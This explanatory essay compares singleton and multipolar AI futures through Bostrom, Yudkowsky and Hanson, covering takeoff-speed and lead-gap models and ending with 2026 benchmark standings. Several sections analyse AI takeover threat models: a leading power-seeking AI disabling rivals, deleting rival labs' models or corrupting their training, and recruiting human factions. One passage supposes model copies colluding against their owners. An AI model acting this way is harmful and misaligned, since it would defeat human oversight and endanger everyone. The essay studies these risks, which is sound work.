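# One dominant AI or many: Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson on singletons and multipolar worlds

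## What a singleton and a multipolar world are

People who expect machines to exceed human ability disagree about who would hold power afterwards. Some think a single agent, perhaps an AI, would control the world. Others think many AIs, companies and governments would go on competing and trading, much as people and firms do now. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024, named the first outcome a "singleton" and examined both outcomes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argues that one AI will pull ahead of everyone else, and that even a balance among several AIs would not protect humans. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, and later described a competitive world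 of digital minds in *The Age of Em* (2016).

The dispute matters in practice. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) traces much of the talk of an AI race, and part of the early case for investing in AI companies, to the assumption that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) can keep the advantage forever. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

### Bostrom's definition

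A singleton, as Bostrom defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. The agency would at least be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

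Bostrom's examples of singletons vary widely. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be one. So could a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest, provided that nobody else was strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a case with no ruler, in which a moral code spreads until everyone obeys it. Suppose the code requires followers to favor one another. As their number grows, outsiders lose more by staying out. If followers can also monitor one another and punish cheats, joining may become the selfish choice for the holdouts. Once the code is universal, and detailed enough to steer world society toward common goals, it counts as a singleton.

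A singleton can contain a great variety of independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, because the definition requires unity only at the highest level of decision-making. A superintelligent machine could keep the peace so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it, and could even encourage diversity among them. World government is therefore just one kind of singleton, and a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach.

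In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Diego Caleiro suggested that an agency would count as a singleton even if all it could do was halt evolutionary selection. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a singleton so limited would not matter much, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. His doubt seems right, because to halt selection everywhere, an agency would have to control who reproduces and who gets resources, which is already most of Bostrom's second power.

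In this debate, the opposite of a singleton is a multipolar scenario, which Grace's group defined in *Superintelligence 17* as a situation in which no single agent takes over the world. It might come about by itself, or people might aim for it as a safety measure. It is harder to analyze than a singleton, because a forecaster has to know how the agents would interact as well as what each of them wants.

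Current usage is often looser. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world, with one ultra-powerful AI, and a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AIs. A world republic whose citizens all had their own powerful AIs would be plural in Naam's sense but still a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

### What a singleton could fix, and what could go wrong

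Bostrom's examples can all solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and everyone ends up worse off. He lists four such problems that may matter for humanity's long-term future.

- Arms races could end in enormous destruction or extinction, and are costly even when no war follows.
- A race to colonize space could burn up resources that all the colonists might have shared, an outcome that Hanson himself predicted in a 1998 model.
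- One state, group or person could gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or to take most of the wealth.
- Evolution could favor forms of life that nobody would want to see inherit the future. A singleton could change which traits bring reproductive success.

The third item is an awkward argument for a singleton, because the group that seized everything might itself become one. Bostrom acknowledges this but replies that a singleton formed beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly, so the argument supports early agreement rather than whoever wins a race.

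Bostrom's main objection to singletons is that if one goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". When a single state goes bad, other states limit the damage. A country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Its neighbors may intervene, some of its people may leave, and foreign technology may arrive. Reformers can also point to a better-run society next door. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the risk by keeping a range of different societies within itself, but this safeguard depends on the goodwill of the singleton it is meant to guard against. He also lists two other disadvantages: extra bureaucracy, and the danger that somebody tries to create a singleton by force while opponents can still fight back.

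### The singleton hypothesis

Separately from his list of benefits, Bostrom discusses the singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he called this an open question, but said that in his opinion it is "more likely true than not".

Bostrom gave several reasons why a singleton might form. People have organized themselves on ever larger scales over history, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and he extrapolates this trend to a singleton. Better surveillance, lie detection and AI could make central control easier. A breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could give one agency a lead, which it could then use to stop others from catching up. Public support might also grow if coordination failures became more obvious, particularly after a catastrophe, as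 the League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded in response to world wars. Finally, a singleton with good enough security technology might never fall.

The historical trend is probably the weakest of these. Political units have split as well as merged, and the United Nations has grown from 51 founding members to 193, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom himself names cryptography as a technology that could work against a centralized singleton. His estimate of "more likely true than not" is for the combined chance of a treaty, a republic, a dictatorship, a shared morality or a machine, so someone could accept it and still think it very unlikely that one AI will take over the world.

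Bostrom's recent papers have a different emphasis but do not offer a new estimate. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, with shares open to investors and governments around the world. He remains "agnostic" on whether one company or several would be better. He now relies on wide ownership to protect against extreme inequality, whereas in 2005 he relied on a singleton created in advance. He compares distributions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and 1 when one person holds everything. A project owned only by Americans, in equal shares, would score about 0.96, while world stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. He also considers the chance "quite remote" that the United States, China and other leading countries would all close their own projects in favor of a joint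 one.

Bostrom is not withdrawing the hypothesis here, since the plan is meant for an intermediate stage before full superintelligence and he leaves open how the world should govern itself later. In a preface, he adds that he is not putting the model forward out of great conviction. The following year, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) took up the different problem of when to build superintelligence, judged by the interests of people who already exist. In that paper's preface, he sets aside the impersonal question of how to minimize existential risk, and the long-run argument about singletons mostly belongs to that question.

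### Three questions

"One AI or many?" combines three questions: whether one project will pull ahead of all the others, whether a multipolar world would last if none does, and whether a singleton or a multipolar world would be better. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a first project strong enough to decide what happens next for the world, but notes that it might hand power back by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders. That project would have pulled ahead, but the result would not necessarily be a singleton.

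Yudkowsky answers yes to the first question. He expects recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process of improving AI, so that gains lead to further gains. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* describes the result he foresees, known as FOOM or local takeoff, as one system going through an intelligence explosion and rapidly outstripping every competitor. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom thinks the answer depends largely on how fast the takeoff is and on the lead, which is how far ahead in time the first project is of the next. A large enough lead in technology and other resources would give that project a decisive strategic advantage, sufficient for complete world domination. Hanson answers no, because he expects progress to come from many innovations spread across many firms. Grace's group called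 him "perhaps the loudest proponent" of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

Hanson expects a multipolar world to stay competitive, held together by law and trade. Bostrom thinks it could later give way to a singleton. Yudkowsky objects that even if a balance among superintelligences were stable, they could make deals with each other and leave humans out.

Hanson prefers competition and distrusts world government. Yudkowsky cares much less about the number of AIs than about alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. Without alignment, he expects disaster whether there is one AI or many. Bostrom wants the coordination that a good singleton could provide but fears a bad one. In Bostrom's 2025 paper, the better choice depends on what the main danger is. If AGI is basically another general-purpose technology, competition should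 bring faster progress and lower prices. If AGI could escape human control, the leading developer may need to pause and test its safeguards, which it can hardly do with less careful rivals close behind.

Naam instead argues from history that plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for their people's freedom and welfare, and that the burden of proof therefore falls on those who want a singleton. This is a fair reason for caution. But nobody has ever lived under a singleton, and even the worst dictatorships on record had foreign rivals, so we can't tell from history how much worse a dictatorship without rivals would be, or how well a good singleton might do.

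### Sooner or later

Bostrom and Hanson disagree partly about timing. The singleton hypothesis is that a singleton will form "eventually", with no deadline, while Hanson's forecasts are mostly about the arrival of advanced AI and the era that follows. A competitive era could come first and a singleton later, and then both men would be partly right.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows that a multipolar world could become a singleton. A 2020 summary of the book on the blog Productivity Readers gives two ways this could happen. A second technological transition could give one superintelligence a decisive advantage, or the competitors could unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* applied the first to Hanson's scenario, which begins with ems, software copies of particular human brains that think and work as the originals would. Research on other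 kinds of AI would continue in that world, so it might not stay multipolar for long. Another commenter thought a lack of capital might hold back a second transition. If the population kept growing and wealth kept being shared out, everyone might approach a Malthusian condition, in which typical income only covers the cost of staying alive or running. Nobody would then have capital to spare for the research needed.

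The likelihood of a singleton depends heavily on the time horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that a singleton has a 5% chance of forming in any given century and never breaks up once formed. The chance that the world is still multipolar after *n* centuries is then 0.95 to the power *n*, or about 60% after a thousand years and 8% after five thousand. On these numbers, Hanson would probably be right for the first thirteen centuries or so, and Bostrom after that. This assumes that the chance of a singleton forming stays constant. If independent colonies spread through space faster than anyone can unite them, that chance could shrink each century, and a singleton might never form.

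Yudkowsky's disagreement with Hanson can't be resolved in the same way, because they make opposite predictions about the takeoff itself.

### What counts as one agent

The other source of confusion is how to count AIs. A company may run a million copies of one model for different customers, but for this debate, identical software doesn't settle whether they are one AI or a million. If two rival banks each use a copy to negotiate against the other, and each copy faithfully serves its own bank, the copies count as two parties with opposed interests.

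Whether a group of AIs is a singleton depends on how far its members act together. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom denied that corporations or the scientific community are superintelligences, partly because they are not integrated enough to count as "intellects". The reading group's notes in *Superintelligence 8* likewise explain a singleton as something internally coordinated that has no opponents. A million quite different AIs could therefore be a singleton if they were all bound by one code that they reliably enforced. A million copies of one AI working for competing owners would not be, because they would be uncoordinated and have opponents.

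A model is hard to classify if its copies usually serve their owners but share a goal of their own from training. If that goal took priority when the stakes were high, the copies might act together against all their owners, and a market that had looked competitive would turn out to contain one very large agent. In his 2005 note, Bostrom counts agents who have come to hold the same values as a single agency, so these copies could qualify. The number of AI products on sale is therefore weak evidence of how many agents there are. How the copies behave when their owners' interests conflict would be better evidence.

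A company can lead the world in AGI without being a singleton. In one version of Bostrom's 2025 plan, a single American firm leads with government help and few serious competitors. The United States government could still block its products or halt its development of more advanced models, and China could continue its own project.

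## Theory: when a lead in AI becomes control of the world

In chapters 4 and 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains how a lead in AI might turn into control of the world. His argument depends on how quickly an AI would improve, how far that would put the first project ahead of its rivals, and whether that project would use its advantage to form a singleton.

### How fast an AI could improve

Bostrom dates the takeoff from the moment an AI matches one ordinary adult to "strong superintelligence", far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He writes the speed as a fraction:

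Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If a thousand good engineers spend a year on a model and barely improve it, its recalcitrance is high. Neither quantity has agreed units, so Bostrom calls the formula qualitative. But it does show that a takeoff could be fast because the AI becomes easier to improve or because much more effort goes into improving it.

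Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. Programmers might be missing a single key insight, and once they found it, their AI might jump straight past human ability. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at machine speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. And if the first such AI ran on one PC, a million dollars would buy it thousands of times as much hardware. Bostrom calls these unused reserves of text and hardware overhangs.

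In *Superintelligence 6*, the online reading group's discussion of this chapter, one commenter found the case for a fast takeoff weak because developers would probably have used up any cheap hardware and readable text on the way to human level. Today's language models did learn from much of the internet while they were still well below a skilled adult at most work. Bostrom had limited his claim to an AI that reached human level without that material. He also allowed that the first human-level AI might come from a large project on expensive supercomputers, which would be hard to scale up cheaply.

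The argument therefore depends mostly on optimization power. At first people supply nearly all of it, and a promising project attracts more money and researchers. The AI eventually reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than the project's staff and the outside world combined. From then on, each gain in the AI's ability also increases the optimization power available for the next gain.

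Bostrom works through two illustrative cases. In the first, recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, so its intelligence grows exponentially. In the second, people working at a constant rate double the system's capability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as capability rises. Once the AI contributes as much as the people do, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months. The equation gives infinity at exactly 18 months, so physical limits would have to break the pattern before then. The second case depends entirely on recalcitrance continuing to fall, and Bostrom admits that nobody knows how it will change as capability rises. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he doesn't rule out a slow one.

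### Yudkowsky's local takeoff

Yudkowsky had made a bolder forecast in 2008, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He expected a local takeoff to last "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the design of the human brain, which has stayed fixed through human history. Natural selection built the brain over millions of years. People then used it to develop farming, science and engineering, but they could not use science to redesign the brain itself. An AI could redesign its own mind. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and the AI uses the old method. It can install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it.

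Yudkowsky does not think every self-improving program takes off. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run, might optimize its own code once, gain 50% in speed and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more on average and grows if each leads to 1.0006. He therefore expects an AI's self-improvement either to fizzle or to explode. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he considers very unlikely.

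We can check this with Bostrom's fraction. Suppose, as an illustration, that the AI itself supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and that recalcitrance varies as some power of that intelligence. Suppose also that two identical projects follow the same path, one a fixed time behind the other.

| As the AI improves, recalcitrance... | Growth | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|
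| falls | faster than exponential | keeps rising |
| stays constant | exponential | stays constant |
| rises | continues, at a falling percentage rate | shrinks toward 1 |

Yudkowsky is right that few cases fall in the middle row, but the bottom row covers a wide range, and many of its cases are nothing like a fizzle. For example, if recalcitrance rises as the square root of intelligence, intelligence still grows as the square of time, with no ceiling. AI could then become vastly superhuman while the followers steadily closed the gap in relative terms.

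Yudkowsky's evidence against rising recalcitrance comes from evolution. Natural selection pushed on brains with roughly constant force, and he sees no sign that progress slowed on the way to humans. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. This is evidence, but only about blind selection up to the human level. He concedes that intelligent design of minds might meet diminishing returns where evolution did not. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns on investment in intelligence, so that everyone could see which curves were inconsistent with history.

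A fast takeoff would not produce one winner if everybody shared in it, and Hanson's main objection was that they would. Yudkowsky replied that improvements would stay where they were made. In 2008 a developer could buy data for a new AI program but not ready-made knowledge or skills, because programs with different designs could not use one another's internal representations. Even two copies of the same program, on seeing their first apple, would each form a concept of it that the other could not simply read.

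That premise fits current AI development poorly. Developers now routinely download a trained model and build on it, and methods that work on one company's language models often work on another's. Yudkowsky also considered a world in which AIs did trade their improvements, and he thought humans would fare no better there, because nobody could install the upgrades in a human brain. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also covers a world with several builders.

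### From speed to a gap between projects

Bostrom starts chapter 5 by considering how the speed of a takeoff affects whether projects go through it one at a time or together. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. A moderate takeoff could go either way. In most past technology races between great powers, which the next section examines, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead.

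Other factors can narrow or widen the gap. Followers copy the leader's ideas, and a government may tax the leader, break it up or seize it. But copying gets harder when a follower falls too far behind, because the leader may have moved to technology that the follower can't use. The leader may also stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. Bostrom adds that an AI could grow without some of the problems of a large organization, such as disgruntled employees selling its secrets, because its parts need not have wishes of their own.

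Bostrom thinks that even a rival that can watch the leader closely might need months to switch to a better method. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, a reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another replied years later that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost. Both points seem fair, but they suggest a delay of weeks or months that a determined government could shorten. Keeping the code and the trained model secret would probably protect a lead better than the difficulty of copying them.

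Bostrom's best example, on pages 82 and 83 of *Superintelligence*, has two projects whose takeoffs overlap. Each needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before its rival, so it finishes at month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The leader can use those three months to disable its rival.

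The faster AI capability grows, the larger the advantage from a given head start. If capability doubles every *D* and the lead is *L*, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*. As a hypothetical example, a six-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.4 if capability doubled every year and 64 if it doubled every month.

The formula assumes a steady doubling time, but Bostrom worries about one that shrinks. If an identical project ran six months behind the leader in his second case above, the leader would be ahead by a factor of about 1.3 at the crossover, 2.3 a year later, and 260 just before month 18, when it has improved a thousandfold since the crossover. The race would therefore look close for most of the takeoff, and observers could easily conclude that nobody would pull away.

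### How large a gap would be enough

Paul Christiano was skeptical in the same reading-group post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an invention earns more by selling it than by hoarding it, and because the rest of the world together does more research than the group can. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He considered this conceivable but unlikely.

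By this formula, a team with a six-month lead would need its capability to double in less than about 14 days to achieve a 10,000-fold gain, which takes about 13.3 doublings. A project with a budget 100 times larger needs only a 100-fold gain, so a doubling time of about 27 days would be enough, only twice as long despite the hundredfold increase in spending. Both figures assume that capability turns directly into output. This assumption favors the leader, because factories, laboratories and customers may not keep up.

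A well-known forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner falls between the two thresholds. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, in a year or less. If a 100,000-fold gain came at a steady rate over a full year, efficiency would double every 22 days, and a six-month lead would be worth a factor of about 300. That would be more than enough for the hundred-billion-dollar project but far too little for the billion-dollar one. However, these are gains in how efficiently developers use computing power, and 300 times the efficiency need not mean 300 times the economic or military strength.

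Diego Caleiro objected in the comments that a project might need less power than Christiano assumed. It might need to overpower only the world's armies, or it could steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave a billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a rich firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with large-scale theft. He did see a danger if the world suddenly discovered that AI research mattered far more than anything else, because a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then hold 90% of the resources that mattered.

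Other readers brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Critics responded that disease and many local allies had helped the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human factions too. His reply weakens any test based on output alone, but it also implies that the AI's success would depend on whether people choose to help it.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, considered the same problem in January 2026, looking at the methods of current AI companies. He argues that for a leader to gain a decisive advantage, self-improvement must keep producing gains, and capability must double in much less time than the lead lasts. He doubts both. Developers of language models have had to multiply their resources for each equal improvement in a model's predictions, which suggests diminishing returns. Training a successor model took three to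 six months when he wrote, so a project with a six-month lead could train one or two generations in that time. For capability to grow 100-fold in two generations, each would have to be ten times as capable as the last. New chips and power supplies also take months or years to arrive.

The leader must then turn its capability into control before its rivals catch up. Millidge thinks the quickest way would be to break into rival laboratories and delete their models, or quietly corrupt their training. This would work only if attackers had an advantage over defenders. He suspects defenders generally do better, though he is much less sure about defense against a superintelligence. Winning elections or cornering markets would probably take longer than the lead lasted.

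Millidge leans only weakly against a runaway takeoff, which seems about right. His evidence on returns comes mostly from research that people directed, and automated research may behave differently. He also points out that an AI might learn new skills as it works or improve the software around its model without waiting months for a new training run. Either would shorten the cycle that his second doubt depends on.

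### Whether the leader would take control

A decisive advantage leads to a singleton only if whoever holds it uses it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favored threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the United States instead offered to place nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused.

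Bostrom lists several reasons why a human group might hold back from taking control of the world, and argues that each could be weaker for an AI. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might value a second planet's resources as much as the first's. People also follow moral rules and fear the unpredictable results of a coup, while a superintelligence might have no such rules and be able to predict what would happen. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the rest, 35 of those 60 can later exclude the other 25. A single unified agent would not have this problem. Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have caused appalling death and destruction, whereas a superintelligence might disarm its rivals without killing anyone, or persuade their populations.

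Most of these points show only that an AI *could* lack human restraint. If an AI learned from human writing and its developers trained it to respect rules, it might have a good deal of that restraint. The argument from cost is stronger, but it applies equally to a government that controls a superintelligence. Bostrom's case is therefore good evidence that a large enough lead would be dangerous whoever held it, but weaker evidence that an AI would be much more likely than its owners to exploit that lead.

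The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein turned the leader's decision into a formal model in *The Polarity Problem*. Two power-seeking AIs go through takeoffs of equal length, one after the other. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival prepares a defense. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defense time

In one of their examples, the leading AI needs 100 units of time for an attack, while its rival starts 51 units later and needs 50 for a defense. The rival would be ready at 101, so the leader wins. If scarce resources make both take 50% longer, the attack takes until 150 but the rival is ready at 126, and both AIs survive.

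The length of the takeoff cancels out of this inequality, which seems to contradict Bostrom. It cancels because the model counts every attack launched before the defense is ready as a success and every later one as a failure. In Bostrom's account, a faster takeoff makes the leader much stronger than its rival, and a strong enough attacker could break through a finished defense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that takeoff speed would matter if the odds of success depended on relative strength. They also assume that the AIs meet only once, choose without seeing each other's choice and can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

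Their starting model also has the leader attack automatically. In a later version, it attacks only if attacking has a higher expected value than leaving its rival alone. Suppose, for example, that the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if its chance of success is above 60%, so it attacks a single rival that it has a 90% chance of defeating. If it must defeat five such rivals and the outcomes are independent, its chance of success falls to about 59%, and it doesn't attack.

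Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that uncertainty about who is ahead also favors defense. An AI that might be behind has less chance of a successful attack and more reason to fear being attacked. They are less reassuring than Millidge about the balance between attack and defense. In their reading of cybersecurity research, attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but defenders may gain it as investment grows. A leader is therefore most likely to win if it strikes early, against a few poorly defended rivals, and is confident that it is ahead.

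## The record: how far leaders in past technologies and in AI have pulled ahead

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool has found tools unusually good at improving one another, and it wants millions from a venture capitalist to improve them over many rounds. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main advances for its own toolmakers. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will expand suddenly and "take over the world". Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

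Hanson's own doubts came from history. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he notes in his collected posts with Yudkowsky that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were big and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

### Engelbart's team

The closest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart, an American engineer, proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people design better computer tools, and he had skilled people working on this for years. But he lost most of his funding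 in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need a few key ideas and also "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of builders and users. He thought a small AI team working in secret would have the same trouble.

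One team that ran out of money is weak evidence, and Engelbart never suggested he could take over the world. In a later post, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky thought the feedback in this case was too weak to test his theory, because a mouse makes a programmer's work easier but doesn't change the programmer's brain.

### What decides the winner's margin

In a post called "Friendliness Factors", Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and listed 15 factors that determine how much better the best firm will do than the others. Unequal resources widen the gap, for example, as do early wins that make later wins easier. Antitrust action and trade in which the winner has to buy from the losers narrow it. With more competitors, the best firm beats the second best by less but the average firm by more.

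Lumpy design is probably the factor that matters most for a takeoff. A design is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Suppose each choice is equally likely to be good or bad, and a perfect product scores 100. If everything depends on one choice, about half the firms score 100 and the rest score 0. If a hundred choices matter equally, nearly all the firms score between 40 and 60. Yudkowsky's scenario is therefore more plausible if a few big insights separate ordinary AI from superintelligence, and Hanson's is more plausible if thousands of small ones do.

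Information leaks let followers copy the leader, and shared standards make the leaked information useful. A firm gains little from a rival's engine plans if none of the parts fit its own machines. Hanson thought these two factors explained why the gaps between winners and losers had shrunk over history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, but the gaps were much smaller with farming and industry, which he attributed mainly to leakier information. Those gaps could still be large. Britain industrialized first and came to rule nearly a quarter of the world's people before the United States and Germany overtook its industry.

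Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors but pointed out that two takeovers, the origin of life and the human brain, had succeeded before farming. He added another factor, recursivity, which is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes its own design. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. He also expected rivals to share less if they had different values or believed that the first to finish would win everything. And while any number of people can use a good design, an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out. Hanson replied that he was not sure what recursivity meant and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

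The human brain is a precedent for one kind of mind pulling far ahead of all others. But chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, so the advantage did not spread to them. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends a good deal on how easily developers can copy one another.

### Races between great powers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at races in which competitors could copy and spy on each other. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the American project. The United States launched a satellite about four months after Sputnik and sent a man into space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin's flight. But the third country to send an astronaut into orbit, China, did so only in 2003, 42 years after Gagarin.

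Bostrom's figure for the typical lead, a few months to a few years, comes from races like these, between states that could spend enormous sums to catch up. A company might therefore keep its lead for less time against a government and for longer against a smaller company.

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the collected posts for predictions that later events had tested. It concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, though weighing the topics differently could make the result a draw or a clear win for him.

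Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts and logical rules by hand. Hanson thought it was promising, while Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before ems (software copies of human brains), while Hanson thought it slightly more likely that ems would come first. The review gives Yudkowsky only a little credit for this, because both men were very unsure about dates.

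Hanson's prediction about sharing held up better. He expected AI designs to converge, as the designs of cars and other inventions had, and thought this would help developers build on one another's work. Most leading systems now share one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images. Developers can average the internal numbers of two related image generators and get a model that sensibly blends the two.

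The review also supports Hanson over Yudkowsky on computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the computing power developers used in training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and most of the progress depended on it.

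The original posts soften two of these verdicts. Hanson allowed that other designs might work better than Cyc. He argued more broadly that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and language models did become capable by absorbing a vast amount of knowledge, although nobody typed it in by hand. Yudkowsky's forecast that improvements would stay inside one project depended on AI designs remaining incompatible. The designs did not remain incompatible, so the review is right that his readers would have been surprised.

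Secrecy could still keep improvements within one company. The transformer spread because Google researchers published it in 2017, whereas the leading companies now keep many of their training methods secret. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if companies agreed to limit their models but kept finding better algorithms, those unused discoveries could leak or be stolen and speed up other developers.

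Google's transformer also shows that a single large advance can spread to competitors. It was closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to thousands of small advances, but it gave Google no lasting lead, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

Yudkowsky has admitted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, advanced faster and earlier than he had argued. In 2017 he wrote that he had lost money betting that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would progress more slowly, because reality was more extreme than his own position in the debate with Hanson. A newer version, AlphaGo Zero, had just become superhuman after a few days of playing against itself, without redesigning its own code. That result supports Yudkowsky's view that an ability can appear suddenly. Facebook released an open program based on the same methods within a year, which fits Hanson's view of how abilities spread.

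### The race in 2026

The leading AI companies are now very close by public measures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. When it released the index's fifth version on October 27, Anthropic was first. Google took the lead a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but Anthropic had regained it by November 17, when Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The table gives the score of each company's best model, with Anthropic's latest score taken from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2*.

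| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | First minus third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | 58 | 57 | 50 | 8 |
| October 28 | 58 | 57 | 59 | 2 |
| November 17 | 65 | 62 | 60 | 5 |

Google's year shows how quickly a large company can recover. In April its Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). By late September that model scored only 30 on an older version of the index. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, still 12 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google then closed that gap with one release, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports. Google may still have trailed Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.1 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

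The order of the models also depends on the test. On October 27, six models each led at least one of the nine tests, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

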